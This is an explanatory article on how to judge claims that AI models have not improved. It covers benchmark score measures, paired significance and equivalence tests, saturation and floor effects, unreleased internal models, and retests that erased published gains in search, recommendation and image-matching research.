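# Judging claims that AI has not significantly improved: the size of capability gains and the problem of unpublished progress

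## What a claim of no improvement says and what could test it

People who follow AI often disagree about whether a new model, or a year of research, has brought any significant improvement. Buyers need an answer when they choose a model, and so do governments when they decide how soon to prepare for more capable systems. Most of the disagreement is about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models write text and code, and increasingly use other software to carry out whole tasks. Some claims of no improvement are true, but others rest on tests that could not have detected a gain, or only on the work that companies chose to publish.

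Steve Jones, who blogs for database administrators, made a typical claim in October 2026. In *Today's AI* (way0utwest, 2026), he described four successive versions of Sonnet, a mid-range model from Anthropic, as "the same to me". He granted that the newer versions score higher on published tests. He also said that he gives the models focused jobs rather than large ones, and that he has no idea how to measure the improvement.

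Jones was more candid than most people who make this complaint, but he still left open what the new model might be better at, what he was comparing it with, how large a gain would count as significant, and how much a person in his position could see. The same questions apply to any claim of this kind.

### How companies build and test a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a vast number of adjustable connection strengths, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set these weights. Developers start with pretraining, in which they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. An algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, such as wrongly predicting what comes next in a text. Pretraining takes weeks or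 months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge.

In post-training, developers prepare the base model for use by training it further on selected examples and applying reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. The reward may reflect what human raters prefer or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer. The experts found that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Earlier improvements came mostly from larger models, more data and more computing power in pretraining. Models could therefore keep improving even if progress in pretraining slowed.

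Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, has 150 programming tasks drawn from open-source projects. For each task, the model receives a project's code and a description of one problem, then writes a fix without human help. Tests that the model has not seen check whether the fix works, and other criteria assess how well it is written.

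### Better at what, and compared with what

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the last version on Jones's list, also includes results for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, on many of the same benchmarks. The gains vary widely from one benchmark to another.

| Benchmark | Task | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode | Fix problems in real software projects | 15.1 | 38.8 |
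| USA Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | Prove six competition problems | 55.0% | 79.5% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operate a computer by mouse and keyboard | 78.5% | 81.2% |
| GDP.pdf, without tools | Answer professional questions about long documents | 66.9% | 67.5% |
| BenchCAD, without tools | Write code that reproduces a machine part from pictures (scored from 0 to 1) | 0.267 | 0.266 |
| Firefox 147 | Build a working attack on a browser flaw | 0.0% | 0.0% |

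Someone who repairs software would find Sonnet 5 much better than its predecessor, but someone who models machine parts from pictures, without extra tools, would find it no better. Although both scores in the last row are zero, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 got partway to an attack slightly more often.

The choice of task matters just as much when people compare rival companies' models. In November 2026, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, but judged it bad at software engineering. A programmer could therefore be right to find the top-ranked model disappointing.

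Jones's choice of tasks may explain much of his verdict. He wrote that Anthropic's smaller Haiku models and larger Opus models both often work for the focused jobs he picks. If models of such different sizes can all do a job, that job cannot show whether one version of Sonnet is better than another. way0utwest also found that results depended on his guidance, and that different models were about as likely to give him great results as poor ones. Such variation can hide a real gain. Jones's experience supports a narrower claim, that newer versions of Sonnet have brought little improvement he could notice on short, well-defined work.

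The second question is about the baseline, meaning the earlier model, date or method against which people measure a gain. Sonnet 5 scored 79.5% on the mathematical olympiad, far above Sonnet 4.6 but far below the 96.7% of Opus 4.8, a more expensive model that Anthropic already had. Anthropic could therefore truthfully call Sonnet 5 a "substantial improvement" over its predecessor in the launch post and write in the system card that it "does not advance our capability frontier".

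The baseline depends on the test conditions as well as the models being compared. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks in a command-line environment, Sonnet 5 scored 80.4% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 67%. But Anthropic ran Sonnet 5 at a higher effort setting, which lets a model do more work before it answers, so the gap reflects both the model and the setting. Anthropic handled this problem better on OSWorld-Verified. After fixing a faulty tool and raising a limit on output, it retested Sonnet 4.6 under the new conditions, and the model scored higher than the company had previously reported. Without the retest, Sonnet 5's gain would have looked larger than it was.

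### By how much

"No significant improvement" can mean that a comparison detected no difference, that the difference is too small to matter, or that there is no difference. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, explain the distinction with heart rates. Suppose researchers decide that a difference of up to three beats a minute between two groups of people is too small to matter in practice. They measure a few people in each group and find a gap that chance could easily have produced. With so few people, the true gap could still be well over three beats, so the researchers do not know whether heart rate differs and should not report that it doesn't. If they measure many more people and the whole plausible range for the gap lies within three beats, they have good evidence that any difference is too small to matter.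 With enough measurements, they may even establish that a gap of, say, one beat is real.

That one-beat gap is statistically significant, meaning that chance variation would not readily produce a gap that large if the groups were alike. But it lacks practical significance because nobody would act on it. The small study, by contrast, could have missed a gap large enough to matter.

Ordinary significance tests can provide evidence against the third statement, that no difference exists, but never for it, as Halsey (2025) pointed out in *Saying 'no' with confidence*. Other methods, such as Bayes factors, can provide evidence for it. This limitation hardly matters for AI models, because two networks with different training will almost never perform identically, and few decisions depend on whether they do.

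Trained researchers often confuse these statements. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten journals and estimated that between 76% and 85% of those that discussed a nonsignificant finding treated it as a sign of no effect. Jones was more careful, writing only that he did not know that he had found much difference.

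The remedy is to choose the smallest effect of interest beforehand and then check whether the data rule out anything that large. Lakens (2017) set out this method for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*. For an AI model, the smallest effect of interest is the smallest gain that would change somebody's decision. Some fields have a standing convention for this threshold. Drug researchers, for example, treat two preparations as equivalent when the plausible range for the ratio between them lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Elsewhere the threshold depends on the context, and people will disagree about it. Tomek and colleagues don't consider this a flaw as long as researchers state and defend their choice.

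Jones could test his claim by collecting, say, a hundred jobs of the kind he usually gives to Sonnet and deciding how many more successes would persuade him to switch versions. He would then run each job several times on both versions, with identical instructions, and ask a colleague to grade the outputs without knowing which version produced them. If the grades ruled out a gain that large, he would have good grounds for calling the new version no better for his purposes. If such a gain were still possible, he would need to test more jobs.

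Published comparisons seldom include a threshold of this kind. Anthropic called the two Sonnets "effectively tied" on BenchCAD, where it had tested them on 1,000 parts. It wrote that the newer one "beats" the older on GDP.pdf, where the lead without tools was 0.6 points on 100 documents. That wording does not establish whether the 0.6-point lead is a real difference, or whether a real difference of that size would be useful.

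### As seen by whom

Anthropic has a conflict of interest, because it sells Sonnet and ran most of these tests itself. Jones suspected that the need for profit drives the benchmarks and the excitement around new models. But Cursor, which makes a programming tool, also tested both versions on its own benchmark of real coding tasks and reported 61.2% for Sonnet 5 against 49% for Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic also says early users found that Sonnet 5 finished complex tasks on which previous Sonnet models stopped short. It had reported in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6* that developers with early access to the previous version preferred it to its predecessor "by a wide margin". These are a seller's summaries of what its own partners said, so they deserve less weight than Cursor's figures, but they fit with what Jones saw. A model that has improved mainly at long, complicated work will seem unchanged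 to someone who gives it short jobs.

Test scores can also rise without a user noticing any improvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice. Tests tend to pose tidier problems than ordinary work does.

### Released models and the whole field

Jones and Cursor could at least try the models they were judging. Nobody outside a company can do that with an internal model, which the company has trained and may already use but has not released. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count as internal any model that a developer uses for work that shapes its own research or infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. Other researchers count only models that the developer keeps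 to itself. This narrower definition is the useful one for judging progress, because outsiders cannot test the models it covers.

OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public could use it, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). The paper also lists three later models that staff apparently used before the public did: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Some models may never be released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that a system that automates scarce expertise, including expertise in building AI, may be worth more to a company as a private advantage than as a product.

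Twenty participants interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gave a clear view on what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and 20% expected public release. One described a middle course, where a company never releases its large model but uses the outputs to train the cheaper models it sells. Participants also named factors that work against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. These forecasts come from a small group and do not establish how far internal models are ahead of public ones at any given time.

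California's law SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both touch on companies' internal use of AI models, but Charnock and colleagues found that neither specifies what companies should disclose about it. They proposed, among other things, that developers report how their internal models score on a few public benchmarks.

Companies hold back research findings as well as models. Fortune (2026) reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, and in June 2026 The Information described a wider move by leading AI companies to publish less. The research that is published has become easier to check. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) analyzed 56,800 papers from five leading conferences and found that the share of experimental papers documenting at least five of the items needed to reproduce them rose from 8% in 2014 to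 43% in 2024. That figure covers only published work, and the paper suggests that industry may have grown more reluctant to publish the work closest to its products.

The claim that released models have not improved is much easier to support than the claim that the whole field has not. One released model with a clear gain is enough to refute the claim about the field. A run of disappointing releases cannot prove it, because developers may have better models or methods that they have not made public, though secrecy is not evidence that they do.

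Each of the nine cases that follow is mainly about one of the four questions. The case of a nearly solved benchmark is about the amount of improvement, the launch of GPT-5 in 2025 is about the baseline, and a security start-up's daily work is about the task. The case of the models that companies kept from the public in 2026 is about who could see them. The cases include claims of no improvement that held up, because a method that always found progress would be of little use.

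## A five-point gain on a nearly solved benchmark

Suppose an old model gets 180 questions right on a 200-question benchmark, and a new model gets 190. The numbers are invented, but the situation is common because leading models now score above 90% on many well-known tests. A skeptic might say that the new model added only five points to an already high score, while an enthusiast might say that it makes half as many mistakes. Both descriptions are accurate, but they don't show that the gain is more than luck.

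### Four measures of one gain

The absolute gain is the difference between the two scores, 90% and 95%, which is 5 percentage points. The relative gain divides that difference by the earlier score, which gives 5.6%. The error reduction is the share of the old model's errors that the new model no longer makes. Errors fell from 20 to 10, so the reduction is 50%.

The fourth measure is based on the odds, the number of successes per failure. The old model's odds were 180 to 20, or 9, and the new model's were 190 to 10, or 19. Statisticians usually work with the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, which rose by 0.75.

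A gain from 50% to 55% has the same size in points but differs on every other measure.

| Measure | 90% to 95% | 50% to 55% | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gain | 5 points | 5 points | How many more tasks in every hundred succeed? |
| Relative gain | 5.6% | 10% | By what proportion did successes grow? |
| Error reduction | 50% | 10% | What share of the failures went away? |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.75 | 0.20 | How large is the gain on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%? |

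A company that earns a fixed fee for each finished task should look at the absolute gain, because five more successes per hundred tasks bring in the same extra money whether the model started at 50% or 90%. Error reduction matters more to someone who has to step in whenever the model fails. That person can expect a failure about every ten tasks at 90% and about every twenty at 95%. Going from 50% to 55% helps them much less, because the model still fails on nearly half of tasks.

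Relative gain can mislead on a high-scoring test because it depends on whether people count successes or failures. The same ten questions make successes 5.6% more common and failures 50% less common. The change in log-odds has the same size either way. Log-odds also help compare gains on tests of different difficulty, if a given rise in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds on every question. The simplest form of item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, assumes this. Very close to 100%, however, a single question can change the log-odds a lot. A model that goes from 198 correct answers to 199 gains 0.70 in log-odds, almost as much as the ten-question improvement in the example.

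### Whether luck could explain the gain

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) criticized the habit of treating the highest score as the best without checking whether the lead could be due to chance. Miller, who works at Anthropic, adapted methods that other sciences had used for decades. Miller treated the questions on a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set that the testers could have used. A different sample would have produced somewhat different scores, and the standard error estimates how much the scores would typically vary.

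For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which is 2.1 points for the old model and 1.5 for the new one. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of their squares, or 2.6 points. A 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed gain, would then run from about −0.1 to 10.1 points. Because that interval includes zero, the gain would conventionally be called "not significant".

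But this calculation ignores that both models answered the same questions. Suppose the new model got 14 questions right that the old one had missed, and missed 4 that the old one had got right. Both models got the same 176 questions right and the same 6 wrong, and those 182 questions don't show which model is better. If the two were equally able, each of the other 18 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as lopsided as 14 to 4, in either direction, would occur about 3% of the time. The gain is therefore statistically significant (exact p-value about 0.03). The 95% interval for the paired comparison runs from about 0.9 to 9.1 points.

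This result depends on which questions each model answered correctly, not just on the two scores. The p-value would be 0.002 if the new model had kept all 180 of the old model's correct answers and added ten, but 0.10 if it had fixed all 20 of the old errors and made ten new ones. Readers who see only "90%" and "95%" cannot tell these cases apart, so they have to use the weaker test.

Models often gain some correct answers and lose others in this way, and an unchanged score can hide it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared original models with compressed copies, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Across 1,707 comparisons, the typical share of questions that only one version answered correctly was about five times the typical difference in score. The two versions had identical scores in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions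 right.

Testers can make the comparison still more precise by asking each question several times and averaging the results, because a language model may answer differently on each try. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates the effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. A gain would have to reach 11 points to be statistically significant if testers treated the models as separate samples, 8 points if they paired the models' answers to each question, and 2 to 4 points if they also averaged over many tries.

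Averaging cannot remove the luck in which questions a benchmark contains. This luck matters when a claim is about more than those particular questions. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its 2026 *New Report* that testers should distinguish accuracy on the benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in the first sense but not in the second, which is usually the one that matters to someone choosing a model for new work.

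Related questions widen the uncertainty again. If the 200 questions were split evenly among 20 passages of text, a model that misread one passage might miss all ten questions about it. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test built this way, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if every question were independent.

### When "not significant" can support "no improvement"

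Suppose a buyer has decided in advance that 3 points is the smallest gain worth switching models for. The invented test cannot show that the new model falls short of that, because even the unpaired interval, which includes zero, extends to 10.1 points. That interval is compatible with no gain, a small gain, or a gain three times as large as the buyer needs.

Equivalence testing, which Lakens set out for psychologists, usually consists of two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a gain as large as the chosen margin, here 3 points, and the other checks whether they rule out a loss that large. Both succeed when the 90% interval lies entirely between −3 and +3 points. In the paired example, the interval runs from about 1.6 to 8.4 points, so the data show neither equivalence nor a gain of at least 3 points. They favor some improvement, but its practical value remains uncertain.

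Ruling out a smaller gain takes more questions. If two models were truly equal and disagreed on 9% of questions, as in the example, a tester would need about 620 questions to have an 80% chance of ruling out a three-point gain. For compressed models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Singh calculated that an equivalence test needs 962 questions for a margin of 3 points, 2,164 for 2 points and 8,656 for 1 point. Singh's counts are on the low side because they give each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of success if the models are equal, which leaves only about a 60% chance that both succeed.

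Detecting a small gain is about as hard as ruling one out. Using invented but plausible inputs, Miller calculated that testers need about 969 questions to detect a true three-point gain 80% of the time. A 200-question benchmark will often miss a gain of that size, and a report of "no significant improvement" would then mainly reflect the small number of questions.

### How far researchers follow this practice

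Before Miller's paper, few researchers used any of these methods. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

More recent papers seem to do better, though the samples are too different for a strict comparison. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) examined 628 papers from 2024 to 2026 in which an AI model graded the answers. Between 46% and 67% reported some kind of uncertainty, depending on who coded the papers. Fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run the test more than once.

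Equivalence testing remains much rarer. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None came with a numerical margin stated in advance, or with the question-by-question results a reader would need to run a paired test on the same tasks. The claims may all be true, but the published evidence was not enough to establish them.

Even published error bars may be too short. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical testing procedures are 40% to 60% too small. These procedures can miss errors that come from the grader. An AI judge biased toward one model's style will keep scoring that model too high however many questions the tester adds. Anand estimated that, with a single judge awarding 0 to 5 points, two models had to differ by 0.41 to 1.24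 points, depending on the benchmark, before testers could tell them apart. The median of 60 improvements sampled from published papers was 0.28.

Anand's estimates came from a panel of nine judges, one of which was deliberately weak. Six current judges were considerably more reliable. Judges also did far better when comparing two answers side by side, although a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

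An interval of this kind doesn't account for differences in how testers set up a benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) found that three organizations had reported scores for GPT-5 on the same mathematics test, MATH-500, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%, a gap almost three times the invented gain. Of 213 published results for GPT-5, 95% lacked basic settings that another tester would need to repeat them. Singh raised one model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the rule for extracting final answers from the same output. A five-point difference between scores from two testers is therefore weak evidence of a difference in capability.

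### Ceilings

So far the example has assumed that a perfect model would score 100%. Now suppose that the answer key is wrong on 8 of the 200 questions, or 4%. A model that always gave the true answer would then score 96%. The old model, at 90%, was 6 points below that ceiling, and the new one, at 95%, is 1 point below it. The new model has therefore eliminated five-sixths of the avoidable errors, rather than the half calculated from a ceiling of 100%.

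The same ceiling makes the next improvement very hard to detect. A flawless successor would gain only one point, or two questions, and no statistical test on 200 questions could distinguish that from luck. People who saw scores go from 90% to 95% to 96% might conclude that progress had slowed, even though correct answers can't earn more than 96% on this test. A score above 96% would be suspicious, since a model can match a wrong answer in the key only by making the same mistake, by guessing, or by having seen the key in training.

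A benchmark's real ceiling is hard to find. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted growth curves to the best scores on several benchmarks up to December 2025. The curves leveled off at 94% for MMLU and at 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. But each curve rested on only seven or eight points, and one for another benchmark leveled off at an impossible 104%. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi) reports that Claude Fable 5 later scored 94% on GPQA Diamond, so the real ceiling is above the fitted 92%. Anthropic now considers that benchmark saturated. A curve that flattens may only reflect a pause, so careful testers look for a ceiling by checking the answer key.

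### How common saturation is

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation across 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and are close to the highest achievable. They call it stagnated when the top models' scores are close together but lower, because the benchmark may still separate better models later.

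For each benchmark, the researchers divided the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio, *R*. They converted *R* into an index, exp(−*R*²), which is near 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error. The index was at least 0.7, which they class as high saturation, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 on 14 of those.

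Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated. Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference to saturation, but only four benchmarks had secret questions. Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented quality problems, a category that includes wrong answers in the key.

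The count of 29 depends heavily on how the index treats the number of questions. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions, instead of the number itself, when calculating the standard error, so 200 questions count as about 14. If the two invented models were first and fifth on a leaderboard, the index would be 0.77, or high saturation, even though a paired test can tell them apart. With the full 200 questions in the formula, it would be 0.03, or low. When they varied how much the number of questions counted, the benchmarks stayed in roughly the same order, but fewer than a quarter kept the same category. The index also leaves out the second half of their definition, because it measures how close together the top scores are but not how high they are.

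Coding benchmarks show why stagnation should be distinguished from saturation. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) collected scores up to March 2026 for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. The top five models scored around 80%, within 1.3 points of one another. On GPQA Diamond, the same five were 9.1 points apart, so their abilities still differed considerably.

By June, a table in R&D World (2026) listed scores on the coding test of 88.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for its Mythos 5. Mythos 5 made about 60% fewer errors, and even an unpaired 95% interval for the difference, roughly 3.6 to 10.2 points, excludes zero. The cluster at 80% was not a ceiling, since scores passed it within months. But part of the later rise may not reflect better programming. Akhtar and colleagues cite a warning from OpenAI that scores on this benchmark increasingly reflect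 whether a model's training data included the same software projects. OpenAI also found that some of the tests reject working solutions.

### Differences that remain when the scores are equal

Two models may solve the same problem in different ways. One might go straight to the answer, while the other tries several bad ideas first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether such differences reveal which model is more capable. The study, by researchers from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations, simulated saturation using existing models and benchmarks.

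They grouped models by the half-year of their release. For each group of newer models, they took the three most capable models from the previous half-year and used the questions that all three had answered correctly as a stand-in for a saturated benchmark. They used the remaining, harder questions only to measure each new model's true ability, using item response theory. They then tried to predict that ability from the transcripts of easy questions that the new model had answered correctly. A transcript is the full record of a model's work, including its reasoning and its use of other software. Because every answer in the sample was correct, the score could not help with the prediction.

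The best method had an AI judge compare a new model's transcripts with those of older models whose abilities were known. Across 16 new models in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, the method's average squared error was 0.26. A baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of the older group had an error of 1.37, about five times as large. These errors correspond to typical misses of about 0.5 and 1.2 units on the ability scale. Three other methods, including one that scored each transcript separately, did not clearly beat the baseline overall.

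That baseline was easy to beat because it did not account for new models usually being better than old ones. A forecast that continued the recent trend would have been harder to beat. Even so, the judge's success means that correct answers on a saturated test still contain information about ability, especially in coding and cybersecurity, where the judge beat the baseline most clearly.

The method failed badly on one earlier group, the reasoning models that companies had begun to release in early 2025. These models work through a problem at length before answering. The judge underestimated their mathematical ability by 2 to 3 units, with an average squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for ordinary models from the same period. This error came just when mathematical ability rose sharply, and it would have supported a claim that AI had improved little.

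### Floors and all-or-nothing scoring

A test can also be too hard to show progress. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes this with a simple model in which a question separates two AI systems best when its difficulty is close to their ability. A question that every system fails is as useless for comparing them as one that every system gets right. Both Sonnet models scored 0.0% on the Firefox attack, for example.

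All-or-nothing scoring makes floor effects worse because early gains in skill barely change the score. If a task has ten parts that must all be right, and success on one part does not affect the chances on the others, a model that gets each part right half the time will solve 0.1% of such tasks. Raising its accuracy on each part by 20 points, to 70%, brings the score to only 2.8%, but another 20 points, to 90%, brings it to 35%.

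This effect was central to a debate about "emergent" abilities, a term popularized in 2022 for skills that seem absent in small language models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of scoring rule. They looked at arithmetic problems on which models seemed to go abruptly from failure to success. When they gave partial credit based on how many digits were wrong, performance rose smoothly with model size. They also kept the all-or-nothing scoring but used many more test questions, and found that the smaller models got a few answers right.

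Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, replied that strict scoring is often the right choice, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. In 2024, Du and colleagues reported that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their pretraining reached a certain quality, even under scoring rules that give partial credit. The original argument explains some sudden jumps but probably not all. Still, scores that stay near zero on an all-or-nothing test are poor evidence that a model's underlying skill has not improved.

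### How small gains add up over long tasks

The same multiplication makes a small gain near the top of the scale more valuable than it looks. If a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each step independently succeeds 90% of the time, the whole job succeeds 12% of the time (0.9^20). A five-point gain on each step, to 95%, about triples the job's success rate, to 36%.

At 90% accuracy per step, the chance of finishing a job falls to one half when the job is between six and seven steps long. At 95%, that length is between 13 and 14 steps. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length, even near the ceiling, so going from 99% to 99.5% raises it from about 69 steps to about 138. For such work, error reduction is the most informative of the four measures, and a half-point gain on a benchmark could be a large improvement.

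Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built on this arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, arguing that shrinking gains on short tasks can coexist with rapid growth in the length of task a model can complete. They tested how well models carry out many steps when no planning or outside knowledge is needed. They gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each, then repeatedly named some of the words and asked it to keep a running total of their numbers. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones made almost no mistakes on a single turn.

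The experiment also showed that accuracy per step fell as the task went on, which the simple formula does not account for. Part of the fall came from models making more mistakes when the earlier conversation already contained their own mistakes. The formula therefore overestimates how well a model with this weakness will do on long tasks. Making the models larger did not fix the problem, but reasoning models largely avoided it.

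In other situations, this calculation underestimates the success rate. A model that checks its work can fix a mistake before it affects later steps. The success rate is also higher when some jobs are easier than others. Suppose that half of a company's 20-step jobs are easy, with 99% accuracy per step, and half are hard, with 81%. The average accuracy is still 90%, but the model finishes about 42% of the jobs instead of 12%, and nearly all of those are easy ones.

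Testers also can't work out a model's accuracy per step from its benchmark score. A single question may already require dozens of steps, while a step in a real job may be much easier than any question on the test. The gain from 180 correct answers to 190 could therefore mean a large increase in the amount of long work the new model can finish, or almost none. Testers would have to give both models long jobs to find out.

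## Published gains that disappeared on retesting

In several areas of AI research, skeptics said that years of published gains amounted to little progress, and careful checks largely proved them right. Nearly every paper in these areas reported that a new method had beaten an older one. But researchers had often compared their methods with weak versions of the older ones, and most of the gains shrank or vanished in fair comparisons.

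### A decade of search-engine research

The best-known early case concerns search engines. NIST runs a program called TREC, which gives researchers collections of documents, test queries and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. Teams enter their systems, and the organizers record the scores. Researchers can later test new methods on the same collections and compare the results with those of the original entries.

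Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, asked whether scores on these collections had risen between 1998 and 2008. They tabulated the scores that other researchers had reported, without rerunning any of the published methods. In a companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues put the number of papers at 108.

Dozens of papers reported improvements, many of them statistically significant, but scores on the main task, ranking documents for a new query, showed no upward trend over the decade. The papers often compared their methods with baselines that scored below the median of the original TREC entries, and only a handful of the new methods beat the best entry. On the 1998 collection, Terrier, a free search program released in 2005, outscored all but four of the results published since its release. The same survey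 found steady gains on a different task, picking out key web pages on a topic, so this way of checking could detect progress.

*Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) later showed that people had read too much into this survey. Its graphs mixed results from short queries with results from long descriptions of what the searcher wanted, and the best TREC entries had typically used the long descriptions. On short queries alone, new methods had beaten the best TREC score more than once on every collection examined, and on two collections most of the published results had beaten it. The criticism of weak baselines was still valid, but the claim of "no improvement in a decade" was too strong.

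### Recommendations and image matching

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, went further and reran the methods. They found 18 papers from leading conferences that proposed neural networks for recommending films, articles or products, but could get working code and usable data for only seven.

For those seven neural networks, the researchers kept the original code, data and settings, and nearly always the original scoring method. They then added simple methods, such as recommending items that people with similar tastes had liked, and tried 35 combinations of settings for each. The simple methods often beat six of the seven neural networks. A longer version of the study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), reported that simple methods could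 beat 11 of 12.

One of the seven, SpectralCF, found 50% more of the relevant films than the best simple method did when tested on the split of film ratings that its developers had shared. But that split did not look like the random one the paper had described, because popular films were far too common in the test data. With a truly random split, SpectralCF did about as well as showing everyone the same list of popular films.

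The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10% to 20%. It also beat a well-tuned linear model by up to 5% on some measures, but not on others. The study provides no evidence either way about the 11 methods that nobody could rerun.

In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) retested methods for training image-recognition networks to place similar pictures close together. They tested 13 training rules from 2006 to 2019, plus one combination of a rule with a way of choosing training examples, on photographs of birds, cars and products. Every method used the same network and image processing, and got 50 rounds of automatic tuning on data separate from the test data. They then trained each method ten times with its best settings and averaged the results.

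Many papers had claimed more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training rule from 2006. In the retest, with four trained networks combined, the contrastive loss found a correct first match for 68.1% of the bird photographs, more than any newer rule. The best newer rule beat it by 3.7 percentage points on cars and 3.1 on products. Variation between runs could not explain those leads, so some progress was real, but it was a small fraction of what the papers had claimed.

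### How false gains arise

Such a literature can develop without anyone cheating. Suppose an old method scores 70% with good settings and 64% with careless ones. A new method also scores 70% with good settings, so it is no better.

The developers of the new method need a score for the old one. They may run the old method with careless settings, or copy a score of 64% from an earlier paper that did. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low scores for the contrastive loss to a 2016 paper that used only a tiny fraction of the available training pairs. Most later papers repeated such low scores instead of testing the contrastive loss properly.

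Suppose a baseline scores 64% with little tuning, and developers then spend weeks tuning their own method until it reaches 70%. If the baseline would also have reached 70% with the same effort, the six-point gain comes entirely from unequal tuning. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026), which checked claims about methods that apply language models to networks of linked items, recommends tuning low-compute baselines as much as the new method.

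Luck can raise the score further. A number called the random seed determines the random choices made during training. If scores typically vary by about one point from seed to seed, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above a normal one. A team that reports its best run can now claim 71.5%.

Researchers are supposed to choose settings on validation data, which is kept separate from the test data. If they check the test score during training and keep the best version, they select for luck in the same way. Musgrave and colleagues found that most papers in their field used no validation data. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that the code for two of the seven methods they retested used the test data to decide when to stop training.

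Finally, researchers tend to publish successes. If a hundred teams each try a useless idea and run an ordinary significance test, two or three will find a "significant" gain by chance. If the other teams don't publish, readers will see only the successes.

The paper in this example reports a gain of 7.5 points where none exists. The next nine teams can each start from the same weak baseline of 64% and report a similar gain. Together the ten papers seem to show 75 points of progress, but a careful researcher could have reached the best final score with the old method at the start.

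Even a new method that beats its predecessor in a fair test may not advance the field. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tested two neural networks that recommend research articles, one from 2015 and one from 2018. On one dataset, the older network's top 50 suggestions included 5.4% of the relevant articles, and the newer one's included 7.7%. A simple method that compared articles by their content and readers included more than 18% in its top 50.

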